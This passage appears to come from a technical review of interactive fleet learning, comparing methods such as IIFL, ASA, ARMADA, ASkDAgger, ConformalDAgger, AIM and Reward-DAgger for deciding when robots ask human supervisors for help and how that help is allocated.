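Datta and colleagues ran a larger test with a hundred simulated arms that had to stack one cube on another. Ten programs acted as supervisors, in four groups that each gripped the cube by different faces. IIFL's fleet completed an average of 26.7 tasks over three runs, compared with 7.0 for Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, whose policy outputs a single action. That is 3.8 times as many, although the abstract gives the size of the increase, 2.8 times. With only two groups of supervisors, the averages were 17.7 and 9.3, and IIFL's results varied so much between runs that the difference is uncertain.

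Datta and colleagues kept the policy fixed during the cube-stacking test, so the test did not measure learning from interventions. IIFL also did not reduce the amount of help. The reported ROHE is exactly one hundredth of the average reward for every interactive method, so the supervisors must have spent the same time helping under each. The uncertainty threshold was zero, which probably kept all ten supervisors busy throughout. The fleet completed no tasks when it used the same policy but supervisors were allocated at random. Random allocation had trained the best policy on Fleet-DAgger's robot-hand task, but here it could not improve the fixed policy.

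Datta and colleagues also repeated the block-pushing experiment with four physical arms and two people, this time with an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both ways round were equally long, one person always pushed the block clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The averages over three runs of 150 steps were:

| Method | Policy | Supervisors steer? | Successes | Hard resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
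| Behaviour cloning | Single action | No | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | Energy-based | No | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Fleet-EnsembleDAgger | Single action | Yes | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL | Energy-based | Yes | 36.3 | 37.0 |

The energy-based policy made more difference than the steering. Without anyone steering, it completed almost three times as many tasks as Fleet-EnsembleDAgger did with help. Steering also added more successes with the energy-based policy (16) than with the single-action policy (5).

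IIFL's ROHE was 0.71, about 5.5 times Fleet-EnsembleDAgger's 0.13. The abstract's figure of "4.5 times higher" again refers to the increase. Successes rose by a factor of 5.2, so almost all of the gain came from completing more tasks rather than from using less human time.

Each person served two arms, and most of their work was resets. Each reset took five steps, so 37 resets used 185 of the two people's 300 steps in a run, leaving at most 115 for steering. The arms were therefore out of action for at least 31 per cent of fleet time. Datta and colleagues do not report idle time, but the true figure may be higher because IIFL helps uncertain robots before failed ones, so a failed arm could wait while both people steered.

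The method is also slow to run. On one graphics processor, choosing actions for a hundred robots took 0.49 seconds and measuring their uncertainty took 0.99 seconds. An ensemble of five ordinary networks took 0.006 and 0.003 seconds for the same two steps. A delay of a second or more is acceptable between pushes of a block, but a walking robot could fall in that time.

IIFL still assumes that every supervisor is nearly optimal. If one person steers badly, the model may learn the poor action as another valid choice. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) treats differences between people as differences in competence and tries to assign each failure to the operator best able to handle it. IIFL is a better fit when supervisors are equally skilled but have different habits.

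Diffusion policies can also represent several good actions. They generate an action by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, so different starting noise can lead to different valid routes. *Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision* (Shen, 2026) used one in the fleet benchmark, with the model's error at removing noise as the uncertainty score. On the robot-hand task, the diffusion policy succeeded more often than the benchmark's ordinary network. The signal for requesting help also changed, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. Shen also found that adjusting the request threshold according to the outcomes of attempts kept requests closer to the budget.

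### Robots that need the same lesson

If ten robots fail to grip the same unfamiliar box, all ten have high uncertainty, and a ranking by individual score sends all ten supervisors to them. The shared policy then receives ten almost identical corrections. Akcin, Unuvar and colleagues (2023), in *Fleet Active Learning*, described the same waste in collecting data for robots' perception systems, where separate robots may select similar examples, and proposed having the fleet choose its examples collectively. In *Fleet Supervisor Allocation*, Akcin and colleagues applied this idea to supervisors with a method called Adaptive Submodular Allocation (ASA).

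A function that assigns a value to every set of robots is *submodular* if adding a robot to a larger set never brings more than adding it to a smaller one. Formally, if set A is contained in set B and robot x is in neither, then

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

Oguzhan A. (2024), in a summary of ASA, gives the value of helping a set of robots X as

f(X) = Σ_i max_{j in X} c_j · M_ji.

M_ji is how much robot i gains when a supervisor helps robot j, and c_j describes robot j's network connection. In the simplest case, c_j is 1 if the connection works and 0 if it doesn't. For each robot, the formula counts only the most useful of the lessons supervisors give, so a second lesson on the same problem adds little.

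In another example with invented values, three robots have working connections. Robots A and B have nearly the same problem, and robot C has a different one.

| Robot that gets help | Gain for A | Gain for B | Gain for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With two supervisors, helping A and C is worth 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.6. Helping A and B, which have the highest individual totals, is worth 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 2.1, only 0.1 more than helping A alone.

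With a hundred robots and ten supervisors, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, far too many to compare at every step. ASA builds the set one robot at a time:

1. It starts with an empty set.
2. It estimates how much each remaining robot would add, taking into account the probability that its connection works.
3. It adds the robot with the largest gain.
4. It stops when every supervisor has a robot, or when the largest gain falls below a preset threshold.
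5. Whenever it observes whether a connection worked, it updates its estimate of that connection's reliability.

Suppose A's connection in the example works only half the time. ASA now chooses B first, because the expected value of helping A has fallen from 2.0 to 1.0. It then chooses C, which adds 0.6. Assigning a third supervisor to A would add 0.1 if the connection worked, or 0.05 on average. With a threshold of 0.2, that supervisor would stay free.

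Repeatedly choosing the robot with the largest immediate gain can miss the best set, but this greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value. Let V be the value of the best set of M robots. Adding all of those robots to a partly built set would raise its value to at least V, so at least one of them would close 1/M or more of the remaining gap to V. The robot with the largest gain does at least as well. After M choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/M)^M of V, which is 35 per cent with ten supervisors and never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent. Golovin and Krause extended guarantees of this type in *Adaptive Submodularity* to decisions that depend on the uncertain outcomes of earlier ones.

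The proof concerns the value of f and doesn't directly show how many tasks the fleet completes. It also assumes that the rule can keep assigning robots until every supervisor has one, but ASA may stop earlier.

Akcin and colleagues compared ASA with earlier allocation methods on a hundred simulated robots in four environments, under several network conditions. ASA had the highest ROHE in all of them, by a factor of up to 3.37. One scenario used a real 5G network to teleoperate the simulated robots. According to Oguzhan A., the improvement was particularly clear where connections were unstable. The largest gains may therefore come as much from avoiding robots with poor connections as from avoiding repeated lessons. ASA also raises ROHE directly by leaving supervisors free when another correction would teach little.

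A robot that ASA passes over may still need help. In the example, B's lesson improves the policy that A will use later, but if A has tipped over, better data won't set it upright. The formula for f measures what the fleet can learn, and a robot blocking a corridor may need help urgently even if the fleet would learn nothing new from its rescue. Treating repeated problems as redundant is safest when policy updates arrive quickly and robots can use them to recover.

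### Predicting trouble on real arms

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, introduced Sirius-Fleet, which tries to predict trouble. Its central part is a *world model*, a network that learns from videos of robots doing many different tasks to predict what will follow from recent camera images. It predicts embeddings, which are compact lists of numbers that summarise images.

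Two more networks check the predictions. A failure predictor flags situations similar to those in which people have previously identified failures, and an out-of-distribution predictor flags situations unlike those the robot has learned from. If either network flags a situation, the robot asks for help. The two networks roughly correspond to risk and novelty in ThriftyDAgger, but they assess the robot's likely future as well as its current state.

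An early warning is especially useful when the supervisor is busy, because the robot can join the queue before anything goes wrong. ThriftyDAgger's robots waited about 20 seconds per request in the three-robot study, so a warning would have to come at least that early to cover an average wait. But predicting that far ahead is hard, and small errors in the predicted images can build up.

Sirius-Fleet also changes its criteria for requesting help as the policy improves, so that robots ask less often. ThriftyDAgger's quantile thresholds lack this adjustment. But a falling request rate can mean either that the robots are in trouble less often or that the system has become less sensitive to trouble. Checking whether failures without a request become more common helps distinguish the two.

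Liu and colleagues tested the system on 12 simulated tasks and 10 real ones. They report on their project page that success rates with and without help improved during deployment, as did ROHE. The success rate with help exceeded 95 per cent, but that includes attempts that a person rescued, so a system that asked for help in every attempt could achieve it too. The success rate without help and ROHE are better evidence that the robots became more independent. None of the three measures shows how many robots one operator can serve or how long a robot waits for help.

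### ARMADA: three towel-folding robots

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for physical robots that detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them. Its detector, FLOAT, compares the whole attempt so far with every demonstration. For each demonstration, it uses *optimal transport*, which matches the steps of the attempt to the steps of the demonstration so that the total difference between their embeddings is as small as possible. FLOAT uses the total for the closest demonstration as its warning index.

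Because the detector compares whole attempts, it is less sensitive to a brief oddity than a detector that tests single camera images. The index stays low if the robot goes through the same stages as a demonstration, and rises if it strays or spends too long on one stage. FLOAT sets its threshold from the index values of successful attempts. The threshold should fall after a missed failure and rise after a false alarm, but the update rule printed in the paper does the opposite, presumably by mistake.

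When FLOAT gives a warning, the robot's request joins a first-in-first-out queue for the next free operator. ARMADA can also *rewind* the robot to the latest step at which the index was no more than a fifth of its current value, while a person restores the scene. For example, if a cup of marbles has tipped over, the person puts the marbles back and the robot resumes from a point before the spill. Unlike a hard reset in Fleet-DAgger, a rewind is followed by a correction at the stage where the robot had trouble, so it yields training data.

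Yu and colleagues tested the system on four tasks, which were pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. Each policy started from 50 demonstrations. They report an average detection accuracy of nearly 95 per cent, more than 20 points better than the best earlier detector they tried. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failed attempts that triggered a warning and the share of successful attempts that did not.

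In a comparison with two other detectors, FLOAT's accuracy was 95 per cent on the marbles task but 80 per cent on the mug task. Even with perfect scores on the other two tasks, its average would be just under 94 per cent, so the headline figure presumably comes from other trials.

| Task | Failed attempts with a warning | Successful attempts without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring marbles | 97.8% | 91.3% |
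| Hanging a mug | 78.0% | 82.5% |

Suppose the mug-hanging robot makes 100 attempts and half of them would fail. FLOAT would call for help in 39 of the 50 failures and miss the other 11. It would also call for help in about 9 of the 50 successful attempts, so almost one request in five would be unnecessary, and each of these would make other robots in the queue wait longer. In the 11 missed failures, the robot might carry on until the time limit.

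A late warning also counts as correct if it comes during a failed attempt. Yu and colleagues show one case in which FLOAT detected an early failure only several steps after it occurred, and another in which a slow but successful grasp caused a false alarm. They acknowledge that the detector reacts to deviations and cannot anticipate them. Where a robot can do damage within a few seconds, Sirius-Fleet's approach is safer if its predictions are reliable.

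### How much ARMADA reduced the need for help

The main comparison was with Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot full-time. Over three rounds of attempts with retraining in between, ARMADA raised the success rate by 25.9 per cent on average, more than four times the improvement under Sirius. The fourfold increase in success rate reported in the abstract is the ratio of these two improvements, not of the final success rates.

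Most of the advantage seems to come from rewinding. Sirius made little progress on hanging the mug and folding the towel, where a failed attempt often leaves the object in a position that is hard even for a person to correct. In a separate test, ARMADA's policies improved much less without rewinding. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether robot-gated requests produce better training data than requests by an attentive person.

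The rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points under ARMADA and 8.8 under Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate because rewinding requires extra help, so part of its larger reduction came from removing work that the method had added. Some failures remained after training because the policy could not judge how the mug was rotated or how deeply the gripper held it. Yu and colleagues doubt that more corrections would solve this, since the problem is in the robot's perception.

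Only one experiment used several robots at once. Three arms folded towels in three differently arranged scenes for 20 minutes, and then the researchers retrained the policy on the new data. They repeated this cycle three times and compared the results with those of a single arm in one scene. The policy from the three-arm setup did better in a fourth scene not used in training. It had learned from more corrections and more varied scenes, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. The paper does not report how many operators served the three arms.

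Yu and colleagues measured how long operators spent intervening, but not how long the arms waited for help. They treated more intervention time as a good result because it meant more training data. In ThriftyDAgger's user study, by contrast, the benefit was the time people had left for other work. Both views are reasonable, but the first applies mainly while a fleet is learning, since an owner who wants towels folded would prefer the operators to have little to do.

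The intervention data give a rough upper limit on waiting. If the three scenes were equally difficult and no arm ever waited, three arms should need three times as much help as one in the same 20 minutes. They received more than twice as much. If waiting explains the whole difference, the arms waited for less than a third of the time:

share of time spent waiting = 1 − (help for three arms / help for one arm) / 3.

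A ratio of 2 would give 33 per cent, and a ratio of 2.5 would give 17 per cent. The limit is uncertain because the extra distractions in the other scenes may have increased the arms' need for help. The full demand would then have been more than three times that of one arm, and the waiting could have been longer.

Retraining only between rounds also limits how much the arms can learn from each other. If two arms fail on the same fold within the same 20 minutes, correcting one doesn't help the other until the next round, so both need an operator. Prioritizing varied lessons, as ASA does, would improve the data but leave one of the arms stuck.

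ARMADA's operators could steer the arms with a remote-control device, but someone had to be at the workspace to reset the scene. Yu and colleagues consider this a practical but temporary solution, because existing automatic resets work only for simple, reversible actions such as picking up an object and putting it down. In a fleet spread over several buildings, the time someone spends travelling to reset a scene could easily exceed any wait for a remote operator.

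## What should trigger a request: error rates, past takeovers or task progress

All the gates described so far turn the robot's situation into a number and compare it with a threshold. ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds to keep requests close to a budget, however often the robot fails. Four later methods instead use error rates, past takeovers or task progress.

*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for requesting help so that it catches a chosen share of the robot's mistakes. ConformalDAgger, introduced in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), adjusts the robot's margin of uncertainty according to its recent errors. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), from Cai and colleagues, uses earlier takeovers to train a network that predicts where robot and expert will disagree. Reward-DAgger, from Li and colleagues,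 uses a separate model's estimate of task progress and ignores the policy's own uncertainty.

| Method | The robot asks when | What sets the threshold | The robot takes over again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASkDAgger | It is too uncertain about its plan, or at random | A target for errors or successes | After one action |
| ConformalDAgger | The interval around its action is too wide | The user; recent errors set the interval's width | On the real arm, after 16 steps if the interval is narrow enough |
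| AIM | Predicted disagreement is too high | Predictions for states the robot has visited | When its action is close to the expert's |
| Reward-DAgger | Estimated progress falls or stalls | Fixed values chosen in simulation | In the next episode |

### Catching a chosen share of mistakes

ASkDAgger suits robots with ready-made skills, such as picking up an object at one point and placing it at another. The robot makes one decision per movement instead of many per second. For each plan, the algorithm calculates an uncertainty u between 0 and 1. The robot asks for help if

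u ≥ g, or otherwise with a fixed probability p,

where g is the threshold. The user chooses one of three targets:

- *Sensitivity* is the share of bad plans that trigger a request.
- *Specificity* is the share of good plans that the robot carries out without asking.
- The minimum success rate applies to the robot and the person together.

Suppose 30 of every 100 plans are bad and the user wants 95 to succeed. The robot then has to ask for help on at least 25 of the 30 bad plans, assuming the supervisor always corrects them. Once 95 plans in 100 are good, the robot asks only at random. Unlike ThriftyDAgger's budget, this target lets the number of requests vary, so the robot may need more help than a small group of supervisors can give.

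To set g, the algorithm needs to know how often plans fail at each level of uncertainty. But the person judges only the plans that come with a request. The algorithm fills the gap as follows:

1. It takes a window of recent plans that contains enough judged examples. To track sensitivity in the robot experiments, it needed at least 15 known failures.
2. It corrects older uncertainty scores for the general trend, since uncertainty usually falls as the policy learns.
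3. It fits a logistic curve that gives the probability of failure at each uncertainty.
4. For each plan that nobody judged, it draws "good" or "bad" at random with the probability from the curve.
5. It finds the threshold that would have met the target on this completed record.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 several times and uses the median threshold.

The random requests provide judgements on plans the robot was confident about. They also catch some failures, so the threshold can be a little more relaxed. If the threshold alone catches a share σ of bad plans, the total is

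σ + p(1 − σ).

With p = 0.2 and a target of 0.9, the threshold has to catch only 87.5 per cent.

Luijkx and colleagues tested the procedure on a program learning to recognise handwritten digits. With a sensitivity target of 0.9 and p = 0.1, the procedure caught 89.9 per cent of errors over all of training, averaged over ten runs. Without the random labels from step 4, it caught only 62.8 per cent, because the remaining judgements came mostly from cases of high uncertainty.

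Meeting the target still required many unnecessary requests. The paper's figures imply a specificity of about 55 per cent in the same test, so the program requested help with about 45 per cent of the digits it would have got right. A precise threshold cannot make up for an uncertainty score that doesn't separate good plans from bad ones. The robot also makes random requests, so at p = 0.2, the value in the robot experiments, it asks about at least a fifth of its good plans however skilled it becomes.

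### Approving a plan instead of making one

ASkDAgger keeps these unnecessary requests short. The robot shows the person its plan, for example by marking on a camera image where it will pick up and place an object. If the plan is good, the person approves it, the robot carries it out, and the plan becomes a training example. Otherwise, the person marks the correct points, which Luijkx and colleagues call annotation.

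The person can also *relabel* a bad plan that would have been right for another command. If the command was to insert the red bolt and the robot planned to pick up the yellow one, the person can relabel the plan as an example of how to pick up the yellow bolt.

Luijkx and colleagues timed these steps while a robot arm inserted bolts into a model engine. Approval took 3.7 seconds on average, annotation 7.0 and relabelling 7.5. Using approval instead of annotation shortened the whole cycle of seeing, planning, answering and moving only from about 40 seconds to 37, because moving the bolt took 25 seconds either way. But when one person helps several robots, answering time matters more than cycle length, because the person can help another robot while the first one moves.

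In the machine-repair model, the number of robots that can work at once is limited to the time a robot works alone divided by the service time. The engine robot's cycle took about 33 seconds, excluding the time spent answering its request. If the robot asked before every action, the limit would be 4.7 robots with annotation (33/7.0) and 8.9 with approval (33/3.7). These limits are calculated from the timings of one 45-minute session, not measured on a fleet. If the same person also resets the scene, which took 8 seconds after every four actions, the limits fall to about 3.4 and 5.4.

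Approval also saves a smaller share of the person's time when they have been doing something else. If they need 10 seconds to turn to the screen and understand the scene, approval takes 13.7 seconds and annotation takes 17.0. Relabelling can eliminate the saving. If the person relabelled and then corrected every bad plan, the average answer would take less time than a plain annotation only if they approved more than about 70 per cent of the plans.

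In simulation, Luijkx and colleagues trained ten policies per method on each of four pick-and-place tasks, with 300 demonstrations each. ASkDAgger's policies performed at least as well as SafeDAgger's and ThriftyDAgger's and needed far fewer annotations. Their version of ThriftyDAgger used a simpler risk estimate than the original. When they gave approvals the same weight as annotations, all the methods performed about equally well on familiar objects. ASkDAgger kept its advantage on new objects because some of the robot's mistakes had involved those objects, and relabelling had turned those mistakes into training examples.

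A third part of the method trains the robot more often on its recent, confident mistakes than on its routine successes. This helped most when the task changed from packing simple shapes to packing household objects.

The simulated teacher carried out each plan, checked whether it worked and then restored the scene, whereas a person has to judge from a picture. If that person approves a bad plan out of habit, the robot fails and the mistake enters the training data as a success, which also distorts the threshold. Luijkx and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, and they say participant studies are needed to assess the mental load.

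### An interval that widens after errors

All three targets in ASkDAgger rely on the person's idea of a good plan staying the same. ConformalDAgger, by Zhao and colleagues, addresses the case where it changes. Suppose a person has taught a robot to wipe a line off a whiteboard in one straight stroke and now prefers a zigzag. The states resemble those the robot was trained on, and all the copies in an ensemble may still predict the straight stroke, so a novelty test is unlikely to trigger a request.

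ConformalDAgger places an interval around each number in the robot's proposed action a, from a − q_lo to a + q_hi. The aim is for the interval to contain the expert's action at all but a share α of steps. Whenever feedback arrives, the algorithm checks whether the interval was wide enough and adjusts each margin q:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (η_t / p_t) · (err_t − α) · obs_t.

Here obs_t is 1 if the expert supplied an action at step t and 0 otherwise, and err_t is 1 if that action fell outside the interval. The step size is η_t, and p_t is the probability of getting feedback at that step. Dividing by p_t gives more weight to feedback that was less likely, which compensates for the steps without feedback.

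With α = 0.1, η = 0.01 and p = 0.2, an expert action outside the interval increases the margin by 0.045, and one inside reduces it by 0.005, so the margin stays level when one expert action in ten falls outside. In the experiment with a physical arm, the robot asked for help when the overall width of the interval exceeded 0.07. In simulation, the probability of a request rose smoothly around a width of 0.06.

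The width of ConformalDAgger's interval depends only on past feedback, not on where the robot is now. A robot that enters an unfamiliar part of the room keeps the same interval until somebody corrects the robot. The method is therefore better suited to detecting a change in what an expert wants than to detecting a new danger in advance.

The simulation results fit this. A robot had to move a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal from the fifth round of attempts onwards. In that round, the share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20 to about 60 per cent under ConformalDAgger but stayed near 30 per cent under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's policy adapted faster after retraining, and with fewer interventions than LazyDAgger. When the expert's goal stayed the same, or only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger.

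On the real whiteboard, the robot asked for much more help after the expert switched to a zigzag, and the retrained policy drew a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger's or SafeDAgger's. In both settings, though, the robot also received unrequested feedback at 20 per cent of steps. On the whiteboard, the interface prompted the person for this feedback at random. A supervisor with several robots could hardly provide so much, but without it a robot with a narrow interval would get no sign that the expert's wishes had changed.

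### What the coverage guarantee leaves open

*Coverage* is the share of steps at which the interval contains the expert's action. Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the average miss rate can be from α after T steps:

|average of err_t − α| ≤ (B + max(η_t / p_t)) / T · ‖Δ‖₁.

B is the largest possible error. ‖Δ‖₁ is 1/η_1 plus the sum of the absolute changes in 1/η_t from each step to the next. If η and p are constant, the right-hand side becomes

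(B/η + 1/p) / T.

With B = 0.1, η = 0.01 and p = 0.2, this is 15/T. After 1,000 steps, the average miss rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the target. After 100 steps, the length of the longest attempt in the cup simulation, the margin is 15 points, so a robot with a target of 10 per cent could have a miss rate of up to 25 per cent. The algorithm resets the interval at the start of each episode, so a long deployment doesn't tighten the limit for each attempt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is for the long run, while robots work over limited periods.

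Zhao and colleagues state that the limit holds in every run, but their proof shows only that it holds on average over the random arrival of feedback. In a run with no feedback, the interval never changes and could miss at every step. The proof also holds only if feedback is no more likely when the robot is wrong, other things being equal. This condition fails when people step in because they see a mistake.

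The most important assumption for a robot in a queue is that a person always answers its request. If no one answers, the robot gets no feedback, and its interval stays the same width however wrong its actions become. If the algorithm keeps using p = 1 for those steps, it also gives too little weight to errors made while supervisors are busy, because few of those steps receive a label. The robot could then meet its target when supervisors are free but miss far more often when they are busy.

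Even perfect coverage would not make it safe for the robot to carry on alone. A very wide interval can contain the right action even when the robot's own action is badly wrong. A miss rate of 10 per cent also allows all the misses to come in a row, perhaps while the robot is waiting for help.

### Learning from earlier takeovers

AIM is designed to predict when a human expert would intervene. It starts with one or two attempts in which the expert watches and takes over, as in HG-DAgger. It then trains a function Q(s, a), which should be high where the expert would intervene. Cai and colleagues call it a proxy Q-function because its values come from takeovers instead of rewards for completing the task.

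For every state s in which the expert acted, training pulls Q towards −1 for the expert's action a_h. It also takes the action a_r that the current policy would choose there. If the two actions differ by more than a tolerance ε, training pulls Q(s, a_r) towards +1. The loss for this part is

the average of (Q(s, a_h) + 1)² + f · (Q(s, a_r) − 1)²,

where f is 1 if ‖a_r − a_h‖² > ε and 0 otherwise.

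A second loss spreads the warning to earlier states, including ones in which the robot acted alone. For each recorded step from s to s′, it is the average of

(Q(s, a) − 0.99 · max Q(s′, a′))²,

where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′. High values spread backwards through the task, as in ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate, so the robot can ask before it is in trouble.

The robot asks for help when Q, a score for its action in the current state, exceeds a threshold β. It takes over again when the squared difference between its action and the expert's is at most ε. The algorithm sets β at the 95th percentile of Q over the states in the robot's own record, and ε at the average squared difference between their actions in the expert's record.

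The expert's decision to take over determines which states are recorded, but the +1 label depends only on how far apart the two actions are. A person may tolerate a large difference on an empty road and step in over a small one beside a cyclist, and Q would learn this only indirectly.

In the driving simulator and the task with rooms and doors, where Cai and colleagues had also tested the older methods, the results were:

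| | Driving: success | Driving: expert steps | Rooms: success | Rooms: expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 1,900 | 63% | 400 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 2,000 | 42% | 2,000 |
| PVP, a human-gated method | 62% | 400, plus watching | 34% | 200, plus watching |
| Expert program | 84% | – | 78% | – |

AIM's policy drove almost as well as the expert program, and its lead over ThriftyDAgger was far larger than the variation between its five runs. Most of that lead seems to come from the second loss. Without that loss, AIM succeeded in 57 per cent of drives, about the same as ThriftyDAgger.

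Whether AIM saves the expert's time depends on the task. In the rooms, the expert acted in 9 per cent of steps under AIM, compared with 27 per cent under ThriftyDAgger. In the driving test, the expert acted slightly more often under AIM (24 per cent, compared with 21 per cent), but the robot learned more from the expert's help.

Cai and colleagues also say that AIM asks less often as the robot improves. On their road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM had stopped asking after 4,000 training steps. AIM's threshold, like ThriftyDAgger's, is a quantile that some past states always exceed, so the threshold alone does not explain the decline. Requests can still become rarer if the highest values belong to situations from early training that the improved policy now avoids. The decline may be smaller on a route where every drive passes the same hazards.

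Trained networks acted as the experts in place of real people. In the opening attempts, they took over according to the same measure of disagreement that AIM learns to predict, so this was easier than predicting a person who hesitates or sometimes steps in too late. Cai and colleagues list the lack of a user study as a limitation, explaining that experiments with people take a long time and give variable results. They also say they have not explored people working with several robots at once.

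### Watching for progress

Reward-DAgger decides when to ask for help by estimating task progress, so it does not need expert actions or the policy's internal calculations. The estimate comes from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model trained on many robot tasks, which takes camera images and a written instruction and rates progress between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues treat two patterns as signs of trouble, a sudden drop in progress, such as when an object slips out of the gripper, and a lack of progress, such as when the robot repeats a failed grasp.

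To measure the trend, the gate uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between progress and time. It is +1 if every estimate is higher than the last, −1 if every estimate is lower and near 0 if there is no steady direction. The robot asks for help at step t if either of these conditions holds:

- **Drop:** ρ over the last 75 estimates is below −0.9, and progress is at least 0.05 below its highest value in that window.
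- **Plateau:** ρ over the last 225 estimates is below 0.

The minimum drop of 0.05 is needed because rank correlation ignores the size of a change. A fall from 0.400 to 0.399 to 0.398 has a correlation of −1, just like a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.2. Neither test can trigger a request until its window is full.

At the simulator's 20 steps a second, the windows last about 4 and 11 seconds. The real arms ran at 15 steps a second, so their windows last 5 and 15 seconds if they are counted in control steps. They presumably are, because Robometer rated only every fourth step on the real arms, and a window of 225 ratings would have lasted the whole 60-second episode.

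Li and colleagues first compared gates on four simulated household tasks, with 150 test attempts per task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a gate catches and the share of successes it leaves alone. Reward-DAgger's best balanced accuracy was at least 0.96 on every task and higher than any other gate's, but these best scores came from settings tuned on attempts at the same task.

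The fixed values above were tuned on four tasks together, two of which were also in the accuracy test. Compared with settings chosen for each task, they gave balanced accuracy 1.3 percentage points lower on one of the two test tasks not used for tuning and 0.4 points higher on the other. A supervisor could therefore probably use the gate on a similar new task without adjusting it. Settings tuned on a single task transferred less reliably.

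Higher accuracy also means a later request. The gate could reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80 with requests coming an average of 7 to 9 seconds into a failed attempt, depending on the task. Reaching 0.95 took 12 to 18 seconds. Li and colleagues did not mark when each failure began, so these times run from the start of the attempt. They show how much longer the gate waits to be more accurate, but not how quickly it reacts to a failure.

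### ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger on real arms

Li and colleagues then used the same fixed settings on a real robot arm and compared Reward-DAgger with ThriftyDAgger and the gate from *Diff-DAgger* (2024). Diff-DAgger works with diffusion policies. It calculates the policy's error in removing noise from its own proposed action and requests help if the error is above a threshold.

All three methods started from the same large pretrained policy. In each of two rounds, they collected 1,500 steps (100 seconds) of human control and then retrained the policy. The table shows how often the robot succeeded without help in 20 attempts per policy.

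| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Putting a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Moving bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Emptying a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

With 20 attempts per task, ThriftyDAgger's lead of 5 percentage points on the bread task is a single attempt. On the stacking task, the robot succeeded 16 times after Reward-DAgger and 11 times after ThriftyDAgger, a difference of less than two standard errors. Over all four tasks, it succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts after Reward-DAgger, 44 after Diff-DAgger and 42 after ThriftyDAgger, compared with 39 before any of this training. Reward-DAgger probably did best, but the margin could be due to chance.

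Every method had the same amount of human steering, unlike in the original peg-insertion test, but the steering may not have been equally useful. ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger often asked for help during attempts that were going well, so some of their 1,500 steps probably showed the robot what it could already do.

Reward-DAgger depends on how well its reward model works on the task. Robometer's training data included the same or similar examples for every task except emptying the basket, and the gate still worked well there. When Li and colleagues replaced Robometer with another reward model, RynnValue, without changing the settings, final success fell from 80 to 70 per cent on stacking and from 40 to 25 per cent on the marker task. These differences are also uncertain because each rate is based on 20 attempts.

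### If the person is busy

In all four experiments, each robot had a person or a program to itself, so none had to wait for a busy supervisor. In the bolt experiment, the arm stood still for a few seconds, but only while the operator considered its plan.

ASkDAgger's robot is best able to wait for help because it asks before it starts a movement. A delay slows the work but should do little harm as long as nothing else in the scene moves. If someone moves a bolt while the robot waits, the plan on the screen is out of date, and the robot would need to take a new picture before the person approved anything.

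AIM's simulated car got an answer in the same step it asked for help. Cai and colleagues do not report how many seconds before a collision the requests usually came, so it is hard to tell whether a person could have arrived in time. The method also has no rule for what the car should do if the expert is unavailable.

The risk is clearest for Reward-DAgger, because its gate reacts only once a failure shows in the progress estimate. Li and colleagues say this limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo, and they suggest adding a model that predicts failures. In the three-robot study, ThriftyDAgger's robots waited an average of 20 seconds for help. If an arm also needs 15 seconds to register as stuck, the total delay is 35 seconds. That mostly wastes time when an arm keeps missing a block, but an object slipping out of a gripper would have fallen long before help arrived.

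Its ROHE scores on the real arm leave out this delay, because the annotator judged whether a rescue was possible at the moment of the request. A rescue may no longer be possible 20 seconds later, particularly if the robot keeps moving, so the scores are an upper estimate for a fleet with a queue.

Reward-DAgger's supervisor also keeps control until the end of the episode. In failed attempts in simulation, the fixed settings triggered requests on average about 35 to 40 per cent of the way through the time limit. A request at that point in a 60-second attempt on the real arm would leave up to 39 seconds. A supervisor who stayed that long to correct one missed grasp would keep every other robot in the queue waiting.

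## Which waiting robot to help first, and when not to join the queue

A supervisor finishes an intervention and finds robots A, B and C waiting, having asked for help in that order. Robot C is blocking an aisle, so each step it waits does four times as much harm as a step of waiting by A or B.

| Robot | Service time, in steps | Cost of waiting, per step | Cost divided by service time |
|---|---|---|---|
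| A | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |

If the supervisor helps the robots in the order they asked, B waits 30 steps and C waits 35, for a total weighted wait of 30 × 1 + 35 × 4 = 170. If the supervisor helps C first, then B, then A, B waits 10 steps and A waits 15, and the weighted total is 25.

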